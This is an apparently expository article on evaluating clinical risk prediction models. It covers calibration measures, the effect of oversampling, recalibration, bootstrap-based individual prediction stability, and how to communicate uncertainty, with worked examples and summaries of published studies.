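Strong calibration requires predicted risks to be right for every combination of predictor values. Suppose a model gives 100 women and 100 men a risk of 20 percent, and 10 of the women and 30 of the men have the event. The calibration curve is perfect at 20 percent, but the model overestimates the women's risk and underestimates the men's. Separate curves for women and men would reveal the error, and developers can draw such curves for a few important groups.

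Researchers cannot check calibration for every combination of predictor values. Ten yes-or-no predictors define 1,024 combinations, more than the number of patients in the running example, and each combination would need many patients to give a usable event rate. With continuous predictors such as blood pressure, almost every patient is unique. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), conclude that strong calibration "occurs only in utopia". Researchers can measure it directly only in simulations, because hospital records don't contain patients' true risks. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), for example, reports the average gap between each simulated patient's predicted risk and true risk.

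### The same patients with half the odds

Suppose the model in the running example is perfectly calibrated at the hospital that developed it, where 10 percent of patients have the event. A second hospital has 1,000 patients with the same predictor values, but each has half the odds of the event, perhaps because of better preventive care.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events at first hospital | Actual risk at second hospital | Events at second hospital |
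|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 5.3% | 16 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 11.1% | 17 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 42.9% | 21 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 5.9% | 59 |

For example, in the 20 percent group the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, so the risk is 0.125/1.125, or 11.1 percent. The model still predicts 100 events at the second hospital, but only 59 occur. O:E is 0.59, the calibration intercept is ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the slope is still 1.

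The order of the patients by risk is the same at both hospitals. Counting ties as half, the model's AUROC is 0.81 at the first and 0.82 at the second. But if both hospitals treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20 percent, 150 of the 200 patients treated at the second have an actual risk of only 11 percent.

Calibration fails when patients with the same predictor values have different risks in different places. Lower prevalence alone does not make it fail. A third hospital might have 700, 200, 80 and 20 patients in the four groups, with the same risks as at the first. It would have 62 events, almost as few as the second hospital, and the model would predict exactly 62.

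Prevalence does not even show whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for coronary artery disease developed at 18 European and American centers, where 31 percent of patients had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the higher prevalence there, 44 percent, would suggest underestimation.

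### Expected calibration error, the Brier score and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Machine-learning papers often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group patients into bins by predicted risk, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the event rate in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. The result depends on where the bins are divided. Suppose 17 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 11 percent have the event, as do 13 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 19 percent. A single bin from 10 to 20 percent has an average prediction and an event rate of 15 percent, so the ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 15 percent raises the ECE to 0.06.

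The ECE has the same upward bias as the ICI. After the STRATOS group recalibrated ADNEX, its ECE was 0.017, with a bootstrap 95 percent interval of 0.019 to 0.050. The estimate lies below the interval, probably because resampling adds noise, which pushes the ECE up.

The Brier score depends on prevalence and discrimination as well as calibration. In the example of the two hospitals, it is 0.073 at the first and 0.050 at the second. Lower scores are better, so the second hospital has the better score despite its worse calibration. The score tends to be lower when events are rarer. Giving every patient a risk equal to the prevalence would score 0.090 at the first hospital and 0.055 at the second.

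The scaled Brier score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's score to that baseline, does fall, from 0.19 to 0.09. It still cannot separate calibration from discrimination. Giving everyone at the first hospital a risk of 10 percent would satisfy moderate calibration, but the scaled score would be 0 because identical predictions do not rank patients.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test also groups patients by predicted risk, then checks whether observed and expected events differ by more than chance would produce. Its result depends heavily on sample size. With exactly the event rates shown in the table for the second hospital, the test statistic would be 23.5 for 1,000 patients, with a p-value of about 0.0001, but 4.7 for 200 patients, with a p-value of 0.32. In a very large dataset, the test can reject a model for errors too small to matter.

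Researchers still interpret a high p-value as evidence of good calibration. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of bleeding in patients with cirrhosis, accepts the hypothesis of good calibration for any p-value above 0.05. Both papers by Van Calster's groups advise against the test, which also does not show the size or direction of the error.

### Calibration in cross-validation

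In the running example, the developers can pool the 1,000 held-out predictions, compare their sum with the 100 observed events, estimate the calibration intercept and slope, and draw a calibration curve. Each fold has only 20 events, which is too few for a separate curve.

The O:E ratio from this check will almost always be close to 1. Ordinary logistic regression sets its intercept so that the predicted risks in the training data add up to the number of events. With stratified folds, the average predicted risk in training is therefore 10 percent, and the held-out fold is a random sample of similar patients with the same event rate. The 2019 paper calls mean calibration "irrelevant" at internal validation for this reason. An O:E ratio far from 1 would suggest a mistake, or a method that deliberately changes the event rate in training.

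The calibration slope is more informative. In the training data, an unpenalized logistic regression has a slope of exactly 1, however badly it overfits. In held-out data, an overfitted model has a slope below 1 because its coefficients partly reflect chance patterns, which spread the predicted risks too far apart and do not recur in new patients. A held-out slope of 0.80 means the spread of the predicted log odds should be reduced by a fifth. A slope above 1 can mean the penalty on large coefficients was too strong.

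Neither result shows how the model would perform elsewhere. Cross-validation at the first hospital would not detect the O:E of 0.59 at the second, and neither would the calibration slope, since it is 1 at both.

In one extreme example, models of chronic kidney disease were well calibrated internally, but this did not hold on outside data. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five kinds of model on a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in India, 62.5 percent of whom had the disease. On 61 held-out patients, all five had an AUROC of 1.00, and their ECEs were between 0.000 and 0.022 after recalibration where it helped. The low ECEs added little evidence, because any model that separates cases from controls perfectly and gives risks near 0 and 1 will have an ECE near zero.

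Eniolade then applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23.7 percent of whom had kidney disease. AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and ECE rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. On a checklist of eight deployment criteria worth 16 points in total, four models scored 4 and one scored 2. The models earned points only for having publicly available code, which passed automatically, and for usually predicting a single diagnosis, whether or not it was correct.

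Eniolade is right to call this a stress test rather than an external validation. The Boston data are a demonstration sample, and 7 of the 24 predictors were missing for every patient, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The difference in prevalence, which Eniolade names as the most direct cause of the high ECE, cannot fully explain it. A model that gave every Boston patient a 62.5 percent risk would have an ECE of 0.39. One that was certain every patient had kidney disease would have an ECE of 0.76, which is close to what four of the models scored. Those four must have given almost everyone a risk near 100 percent, and the missing or mismatched predictors are a more likely reason for that than the difference in prevalence. The study shows that a model with perfect internal results can still make useless predictions, but it doesn't show how often this happens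 with properly matched data.

### How many events a calibration curve needs

The traditional rule of thumb is at least 100 events and 100 non-events for estimating the AUROC and calibration slope, and at least 200 of each for a calibration curve. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends calculating the required sample size for each model from the expected prevalence, AUROC and distribution of predicted risks.

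One example is a model that predicts deterioration in adults admitted to hospital with COVID-19, where 43 percent of patients deteriorate. A validation study needs 347 patients to estimate the model's AUROC with a 95 percent confidence interval 0.1 wide. It needs 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorate, to estimate the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) allows for uncertainty about the model's true performance and calculates that 1,181 patients are needed, again because the calibration slope requires the largest sample.

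Riley and colleagues also simulated calibration curves for this model on the assumption that it was perfectly calibrated. These are the approximate differences between the curves at most levels of predicted risk:

| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

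With only 100 patients, the calibration curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30 percent for patients whose predicted risk was below 5 percent. More than doubling the sample from 949 patients narrowed the spread of the curves only slightly, so Riley and colleagues consider about 400 events a sensible target for this model.

The sample size needed depends on the model. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* required about 8,000 people, with at least 400 events, for an interval 0.2 wide around the calibration slope of its fainting model. With the risk groups in the two-hospital example, 1,000 patients and 100 events give a slope interval of about 0.81 to 1.19, and narrowing it to a width of 0.3 would take about 156 events. The calibration curve from those 1,000 patients would also be imprecise at high predicted risks,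 because only 50 patients have a predicted risk of 60 percent, and their observed rate could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. Two hundred events is therefore a reasonable minimum for a curve, and 400 is a better target if nobody has calculated the sample size needed for the model.

These calculations treat the model as fixed, which suits a hospital that will use it unchanged. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, also include the uncertainty from developing the model on a limited sample. In their case study, this uncertainty accounted for 78 percent of the variance of the calibration slope but 12 percent of the variance of the Brier score. Someone who wants to know whether the modeling procedure produces well-calibrated models would therefore learn little more about the slope from a larger validation sample.

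### How oversampling distorts predicted risks

When events are rare, many developers rebalance the training data until half the patients in it are cases. Random oversampling duplicates cases, undersampling discards controls, and SMOTE creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones. (Oversampling before the data are split into folds also causes leakage, which is a separate problem.)

In the running example, oversampling leaves nine copies of each case, which multiplies the odds of the event by nine. A patient with an actual risk of 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9. In the rebalanced data the odds for such patients are 1 to 1, and the model learns to predict 50 percent. For an actual risk of 2 percent it learns to predict 16 percent, and for 60 percent it learns to predict 93 percent. The ranking of patients by predicted risk stays the same. A threshold of 50 percent after oversampling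 selects the same patients as a threshold of 10 percent before it, so developers who want to catch more cases can lower the threshold instead of oversampling.

Real data match this arithmetic closely. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published models with and without rebalancing on ten clinical datasets. In one dataset, 11.1 percent of patients had obstructive coronary disease, so oversampling should produce a calibration intercept of ln(11.1/88.9), or −2.08. After oversampling, the logistic regression's calibration intercept went from 0.05 to −2.08. The model's AUROC stayed at 0.76, but its Brier score rose from 0.089 to 0.201.

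Across the ten datasets, rebalancing lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. In the one clear exception, undersampling raised the AUROC of a model for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. Readers would miss this damage in most papers. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 empirical studies, none of which reports a calibration measure.

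Giving cases more weight in training has the same effect as duplicating them. Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) used such weights in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* to train models that predict emergency hospital admission within a year. They trained the models on the primary care records of 570,125 people aged 65 or over in the UK's Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), about 20 percent of whom were admitted, and tested them on another 63,347. The neural network in the table uses the timing of past events. The slopes and ECEs come from the test set after Platt scaling.

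| Model | Cross-validated AUROC (fold spread) | Test AUROC | Slope | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | 0.705 (0.004) | 0.733 | 0.817 | 0.013 |
| Random forest | 0.734 (0.001) | 0.710 | 0.759 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 0.712 (0.002) | 0.702 | 0.391 | 0.008 |

The random forest had the best AUROC in cross-validation, 0.734, but without correction it overestimated risk, as did the other two models. Weighting is the obvious explanation, because at a prevalence of 20 percent it multiplies the odds by four, which turns a risk of 20 percent into 50 percent.

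The forest's AUROC also fell by 0.024 on the test set, 24 times its spread across the cross-validation folds, even though the test patients came from the same source. The forest was apparently cross-validated without the class weights, so the spread was measured on a somewhat different procedure from the one tested.

The ECE and the slope rank the three models in opposite orders. The neural network has the lowest ECE and by far the worst slope. This can happen when most predictions are close to the average and have small errors, but a few patients get extreme predictions that are badly wrong. Aslam and colleagues recommend the LASSO model and describe it as the only one ready for use without recalibration, but its slope of 0.817 was measured after recalibration, and their appendix shows that its raw predictions were also too high.

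### What recalibration can repair

The simplest repair changes only the intercept. The second hospital could subtract 0.69 from every patient's log odds, which halves the odds and corrects the predictions. Logistic recalibration, which is similar to Platt scaling, also adjusts the slope. Isotonic regression replaces the predicted risks with a step function that never decreases, so it can correct a calibration curve of almost any shape, but it needs more data. The first two methods leave the ranking of patients unchanged as long as the fitted slope is positive, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties.

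Logistic recalibration reduced the ICI of ADNEX from 0.094 to 0.014. The STRATOS group fitted and evaluated the correction on the same 894 women, so the new O:E and slope had to be 1, and the ICI would probably be higher in other patients. At the 10 percent threshold, sensitivity rose from 95 to 98 percent and specificity fell from 64 to 42 percent. Net benefit, which weighs cancers found against unnecessary operations, rose only from 0.443 to 0.444, so the more accurate risks did little to improve decisions at that threshold.

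After random oversampling or undersampling, developers can in principle undo the distortion without new data by dividing the predicted odds by the factor rebalancing introduced, which is nine in the running example. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that this formula repaired undersampling but not SMOTE, which also changes the characteristics of the cases by adding artificial patients. Liu reports that a single Platt or isotonic step eliminated the damage, though the largest reduction in ECE was 66 percent. A 2025 simulation study cited in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found that recalibration could not always repair the damage, which developers can avoid by training on the original data.

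Recalibration can also make calibration worse when it relies on too few patients. Eniolade fitted the corrections for the kidney models on 60 patients, and Platt scaling raised the ECE of one model from 0.031 to 0.307.

A correction that uses only the predicted risk also cannot separate patients to whom the model gives the same risk. The women and men with a predicted risk of 20 percent would still get the same corrected risk, although their actual risks are 10 and 30 percent. If a model ranks patients no better than chance, as the kidney models did in Boston, recalibration can at best give every patient the average risk, which was 24 percent there. Improving on that requires re-estimating the coefficients or finding better predictors. Researchers in Innsbruck improved the coronary model's calibration by re-estimating its coefficients, but they had data from 4,888 local patients.

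## How much one patient's predicted risk changes when the model is refitted

The six-patient example showed that retraining a model can change which patients get treatment without changing its AUROC. A perfect calibration curve does not rule this out either. Suppose smoking and diabetes raise the risk of some condition equally, and a LASSO regression keeps only smoking in one small sample and only diabetes in another. These are the predictions of the two models for 400 invented patients:

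| Group | Patients | Actual risk | Smoking model | Diabetes model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Smoking only | 100 | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Diabetes only | 100 | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Both | 100 | 35% | 25% | 25% |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.63 and a perfect calibration curve. In each, 20 of the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent have the event, and so do 50 of the 200 with a predicted risk of 25 percent. But at a decision threshold of 20 percent, the two models classify half of the patients differently, and the spread across folds would not show this.

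### Four levels of stability

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) distinguish four levels at which refitting can change a model's predictions: the mean predicted risk, the distribution of predicted risks, the risks in a subgroup, and the risk of one individual. They illustrate these levels with a simulation in which half the population has the event, one predictor affects the outcome and ten are noise. They drew 1,000 samples, fitted a LASSO regression to each, and applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 people.

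With 100 patients per sample, the mean predicted risk was between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95 percent of the models. The distribution of risks also changed shape from model to model, so the calibration curves varied widely. Among people with low values of the real predictor, the average predicted risk was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. One person with a true risk of about 0.5 got predictions ranging from 0.14 to 0.85.

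The mean predicted risk and the calibration curve become stable at much smaller sample sizes than individual risks do. In this example, a standard formula gives a minimum of 385 patients. At that size, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but individual risks still varied a great deal. Even with 5,000 patients, the prediction for someone with a true risk of 0.5 could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. Riley and Collins regard a stable mean and distribution of predicted risks as the bare minimum. They argue that a model meant to guide individual treatment should also be stable for subgroups and individuals, though they accept that the necessary sample may be too large to obtain when the outcome is rare.

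### The bootstrap procedure

Developers with one dataset cannot draw 1,000 new samples, so Riley and Collins resample the data they have. The method resembles bootstrap optimism correction, but it compares each patient's risks instead of AUROCs. For the 1,000 patients in the running example, it works like this:

1. Use the developed model to predict the risk of all 1,000 patients.
2. Draw 1,000 patients from the dataset at random with replacement.
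3. Build a new model on this bootstrap sample, repeating the entire original process, including tuning and the selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to predict the risks of the 1,000 original patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 refitted models.
6. Plot each patient's refitted risks (vertical axis) against the original risk (horizontal axis).

If refitting changed nothing, every point would lie on the diagonal. The vertical spread at an original risk of 0.20 shows how much predictions change for patients with that risk. Developers can add a 95 percent range, which leaves out the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the refitted predictions. Riley and Collins call this a stability interval, not a confidence interval, because it describes how the results of one modeling process vary and need not contain the patient's true risk.

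A patient's mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) is the average absolute difference between the original model's predicted risk and the risks predicted by the refitted models. If the original risk is 0.20 and four refits give 0.15, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.30, the MAPE is 0.05. Despite its name, MAPE measures how much the prediction changes, because the patient's true risk is unknown.

A patient's classification instability index is the share of refitted models that put the patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model. With a threshold of 0.16, one of the four refits would change this patient's classification, so the index is 0.25. The mean index over all patients is the average share of patients whose classification changes in a refit.

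### The same prediction task with 40,830 patients and with 300

Riley and Collins applied the procedure to GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 2,851 of 40,830 patients (7 percent) died within 30 days. A logistic regression with seven predictors, fitted to all the patients, had an average MAPE of 0.0027, and no patient's MAPE was above about 0.02. Models built on random subsets of the trial were much less stable:

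| Patients (deaths) | Model | Average MAPE | Example of an original risk and its approximate range over refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (21) | Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 0.030 | 0.5: from 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 752 (53) | LASSO, 7 predictors | 0.019 | 0.4: from 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 752 (53) | LASSO, 7 predictors and 20 noise variables | 0.029 | 0.3: from 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 752 (53) | Logistic regression, 7 predictors and 20 noise variables | 0.038 | 0.3: from 0.05 to 0.7 |
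| 752 (53) | Random forest, default settings, 7 predictors | 0.047 | 0.1: from 0 to 0.5 |

The averages look small because most of these patients had a low risk of death, and a risk near zero has little room to change. Even with 752 patients, the minimum that the standard formula recommends for seven predictors, refitting the model could easily change a patient's predicted risk from 40 percent to 20 or 60 percent.

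Modeling choices also affected MAPE. Limiting the forest's trees to a depth of three lowered its average MAPE from 0.047 to 0.019, matching the LASSO's. Setting aside 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate that forest raised its average MAPE to 0.045, because fewer patients were left for training and 300 were too few to estimate the correction precisely.

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, call all the models that other samples of the same size could have produced a "multiverse". They fitted a LASSO regression with eight predictors to the full GUSTO-I data, and another to 500 of the patients, 35 of whom died. The model from 500 patients had the higher AUROC, 0.82 against 0.80. But for a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.20, predictions ranged from about 0 to 0.8 across refits of the 500-patient model, compared with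 0.15 to 0.25 across refits on the full data. At a risk threshold of 0.10, there was a 15 to 20 percent chance that another model would classify some patients with an original predicted risk of 0.20 as low-risk.

The AUROCs of the models refitted on the 500 patients varied little, with 95 percent of them between 0.77 and 0.82. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would have considered the small model slightly better and quite stable.

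### Reading the plot for one child

Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, used the plot to check a LASSO model that predicts from information available around birth whether a child will have poor mental health at age seven. The data come from ALSPAC, a long-running study of families in southwest England. Of the 6,021 children, 304 (5.1 percent) had poor mental health by the study's definition. The model's AUROC was 0.66.

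For a child with an original predicted risk of 0.20, 95 percent of the refitted risks were between 0.10 and 0.30. The threshold for calling a child high-risk was 0.08, so this child would be classified as high-risk anywhere in that range, even though the top of the range is three times the bottom.

The conclusion depends on the threshold. Butler and colleagues also evaluated a threshold of 0.15, which is in the middle of this child's range of predicted risks, so some refits would reclassify the child as low-risk. Even at 0.08, refitting can reclassify children whose original risks are close to the threshold, as the classification plot showed.

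Butler and colleagues report an average MAPE of 0.008 and infer that instability is very low for each individual. The average doesn't support a claim about every child, because the median predicted risk was only 0.04 and children with a risk of 0.20 were rare. Stability also doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gave every child a risk of 5 percent would be almost perfectly stable but useless. A stable classification can also be wrong. At the 0.08 threshold, the model flagged 750 children, of whom 94 had poor mental health at age seven, and missed 210 others who did.

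### New patients or only a new random seed

Some models change even when they are refitted to the same data, because their training involves random numbers. In *Diagnostics for individual-level prediction instability in machine learning for healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) measured this separately from the effect of new data. They trained each model 100 times on different samples and 100 times on one fixed sample with different random seeds, then compared the predictions for the same 10,000 test patients.

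They did this first in a simulation with five predictors, two of which were noise. For patients with a true risk between 40 and 50 percent, the table shows the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the middle 95 percent of a patient's predictions. Predictions varied about as much for these patients as for any others.

| Model | New samples of 500 | New seeds, 500 patients | New samples of 5,000 | New seeds, 5,000 patients |
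|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic fitting | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

With samples of 500, all four models had an average accuracy between 73.0 and 73.8 percent, so accuracy did not show that the larger network's predictions varied almost twice as much as the logistic regression's.

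Miller and Blume's figures only partly support their conclusion that, for neural networks, a new seed can change individual predictions about as much as a new dataset. For the larger network trained on 500 patients, new seeds produced a range of 14 points, compared with 49 for new samples. The two ranges were closer with 5,000 patients, but they were nearly equal only for the logistic regression fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on small random batches of patients. Much of the seed effect therefore comes from the fitting algorithm, and developers of a logistic regression can remove it by using a deterministic algorithm.

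In the GUSTO-I data, too, the models performed about equally well overall, but the neural network's predictions varied more between refits than those of logistic regression. Much of the variation was among patients whose risk was far above the treatment threshold of about 7 percent, where it seldom changes the decision. The network had more than 34,000 parameters for about nine inputs, so a smaller network's predictions might have varied less.

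Miller and Blume measure unstable decisions by the share of pairs of refits that disagree about whether a patient is above the threshold. The classification instability index is the share of refits that disagree with the original model. If the original model and 80 percent of refits put a patient above the threshold, the index is 0.20, but the share of disagreeing pairs is about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. Readers therefore need to know which measure a paper reports.

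### Effective sample size

A range of predicted risks is hard to judge without some sense of how much evidence it represents. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert it into a number of patients. If N similar patients all have a risk p, the share of them who have the event has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the patient's predicted risk over refits and solving for N gives

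effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk.

For the ALSPAC child, a 95 percent range of 0.10 to 0.30 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05. The effective sample size is therefore 0.20 × 0.80/0.05², or 64. The prediction is about as precise as an event rate observed in 64 similar children, although the developers had data on 6,021 children.

Thomassen and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I. On patients from other countries, all five had AUROCs of 0.82 or 0.83, but their effective sample sizes were very different:

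| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (a penalized regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

The effective sample size can exceed the size of the dataset. For logistic regression it is approximately 1 / [p(1 − p)v], where p is the predicted risk and v is the variance of the predicted log odds, so it grows very large as p approaches zero.

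The measure also assumes that the model is correct. Logistic regression assumes that a predictor has the same effect on everyone's log odds, apart from any interactions the developers specify, so every patient contributes to every prediction. A random forest bases each prediction mainly on similar patients. Thomassen and colleagues note that the forest's median of 4 is alarming, but it doesn't prove that the forest's predictions are further from the truth.

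In their simulations, ordinary bootstrap resampling substantially overestimated the effective sample size of random forests and underestimated that of neural networks, so a forest's instability plot may make its predictions look more stable than they are. A parametric bootstrap, which generates new data from the fitted model instead of resampling patients, was more accurate across the models.

### Making predictions more stable

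Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models*, train a neural network to be stable. They first fit 200 networks to bootstrap samples. They then train a final network on the original data with a penalty for predictions that differ from those of the bootstrap networks:

loss = usual log loss + λ × average gap between the final network's log predicted risks and those of the bootstrap networks.

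A larger λ pulls the final network closer to the others. In GUSTO-I, the average distance between a patient's predicted risk and the median of the bootstrap predictions fell from 0.059 to 0.019. It fell from 0.088 to 0.057 in the Framingham heart study and from 0.092 to 0.071 in SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients.

Matijevic and Yau found no substantive difference in discrimination, as measured by AUROC. The method also requires training 200 additional models and choosing λ. Averaging the 200 bootstrap networks gave even more stable predictions, with equally strong discrimination and almost the same amount of computation. Matijevic and Yau prefer the single network because the averaged networks use the predictors in different ways, which makes their combined prediction harder to explain.

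The improvement is partly a result of how the score is defined, since it measures distance from the kind of predictions the penalty pulls toward. In GUSTO-I, 87 percent of the ordinary network's predictions differed significantly from the bootstrap median, compared with 6 percent in simulated data. If the ordinary network were a typical refit, the figure should be around 5 percent. The GUSTO-I network probably differed systematically from the bootstrap networks, which would exaggerate the benefit. Repeating the whole procedure on new samples and comparing the final networks would be a more direct test.

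More data is the more reliable remedy, and developers who are still recruiting patients can check when they have enough. In *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025) propose rebuilding the model after every hundred or so patients, running the bootstrap each time, and stopping recruitment once the predictions meet targets set in advance. They tested this on intensive care records from Boston, adding patients in random order to the data used to build a six-predictor model of acute kidney injury.

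A conventional calculation had called for 342 patients, on the assumption that the AUROC would be 0.78. It turned out to be 0.67. For an unpenalized logistic regression, these were the sample sizes at which each target was met:

| Target | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Average probability of misclassification at most 0.1 (threshold 10%) | 800 |
| Calibration slope of at least 0.9 after bootstrap correction | 1,100 |
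| Average width of patients' 95% ranges at most 0.1 | 1,500 |
| Average distance from a patient's risk to the farther end of the range at most 0.05 | 1,800 |

Getting stable classifications took fewer patients than getting a good calibration slope, so individual stability is not always the most demanding requirement. How demanding it is depends on whether clinicians will use the risk itself or only whether it is above the threshold. The targets are averages, so some patients will have much wider ranges of predicted risk, and Legha and colleagues say developers should agree on acceptable limits with patients and clinicians. Most developers work with existing records and cannot recruit more patients, but they can still run the bootstrap and report if the data are insufficient.

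### Whether to show the uncertainty to clinicians and patients

Most risk calculators display a single number, but CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, also gives an interval. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59 percent risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval of 48 to 69 percent. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that all models should provide such intervals.

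One argument for reporting an interval around each patient's predicted risk is that it helps reviewers and hospitals judge the model. Wide intervals indicate that the development sample was too small, and they can reveal that predictions are less dependable for an underrepresented group. In a study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy, for example, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. Another argument is that clinicians can use the interval to decide whether to disregard the model for a particular patient or order another test.

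The patient groups consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant telling a patient they had a 70 percent chance of survival, and wondered how reliable that figure had been. The member said that knowing its uncertainty might have changed the treatment.

Opponents of showing patients an interval reply that a risk already expresses uncertainty. If 30 of 100 similar patients will die within five years, nobody knows whether this patient will be one of them, and an interval around the 30 may only confuse. It could also increase anxiety and reduce trust in doctors. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution for similar reasons. The Ewing sarcoma group member also acknowledged that some patients would not want the information and that it may not matter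 when there is only one treatment.

Decision theory partly supports the opponents. When a patient must choose now and has a fixed threshold, the best choice depends on the mean of the possible risks, not on how widely they vary. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5 percent. The fitted equation gives 5.1 percent, but the mean over the bootstrap models is 4.7 percent, which favors no biopsy. The calculator could simply display the mean. The width of the interval matters when the patient can wait and gather more information, or when a hospital is deciding whether to use the model.

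Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing intervals to every patient. That seems right, since there is a much stronger case for giving them to hospitals and reviewers than for discussing them in every consultation. Both uses require developers to release more than a single equation, for example the bootstrap models, so that a calculator can produce an interval for a new patient.

### What the bootstrap cannot show

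Bootstrap samples contain only patients from the original dataset. If that dataset is small and unrepresentative, the refitted models may give more similar predictions than models fitted to new samples would. Developers also make some choices by judgment, such as choosing the shape of a predictor's effect after looking at a graph. These choices are hard to repeat in each refit, and leaving them out hides the instability they cause.

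Bootstrapping also repeats the developers' choices every time, though another team might have chosen a different algorithm or set of predictors. In the GUSTO-I comparison by Thomassen and colleagues, the five models often predicted substantially different risks for the same patient, and bootstrapping any one of them would not have revealed this.

Resampling also cannot show how a patient's predicted risk would have differed if the model had been developed in another population, or in a hospital that measures the predictors differently. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) compares these sources of uncertainty by applying 59,400 models for diagnosing ovarian cancer to the same 100 patients. Modeling choices, measurement procedures and populations could change individual risks far more than sampling did, even among models that performed well overall. A patient's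 stability interval is therefore better read as a minimum, and the real uncertainty may be several times as large.

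## Errors shared by every fold

Random folds all come from one dataset, so a flaw that runs through the whole dataset affects every fold about equally. The AUROC in fold j is then

A + b + eⱼ,

where A is the true AUROC for new patients, b is the inflation caused by the flaw, and eⱼ is chance variation in that fold. The mean over the folds is about A + b. The fold spread depends only on differences between folds, and b cancels out of those. An inflation of 0.15 therefore adds nothing to the spread, and may even reduce it, because scores close to 1 have little room to vary.

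Suppose an export error entered every patient twice, so the 1,000 records in the running example are nearly identical pairs from only 500 patients, 50 cases and 450 controls. If the developers assign records to five folds at random, a test record's duplicate is in the training set about 80 percent of the time. Assume that a flexible model gives each of these test records the outcome of its duplicate, which puts the cases among them at the top of the ranking and the controls at the bottom. It ranks all other records with its true AUROC of 0.80.

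The model can then misrank a case and a control only if neither has a twin in the training set. That is true of about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of pairs, and the model gets a fifth of those wrong. The AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.04 × 0.2, or 0.992. Keeping both records of each patient in the same fold removes the inflation:

| Folds assigned by | Expected mean AUROC | Expected fold spread |
|---|---|---|
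| Record | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Patient | 0.80 | 0.09 |

The correct evaluation has the larger spread because each fold contains only ten different cases. Repeating the flawed evaluation with new random seeds would give about 0.99 every time.

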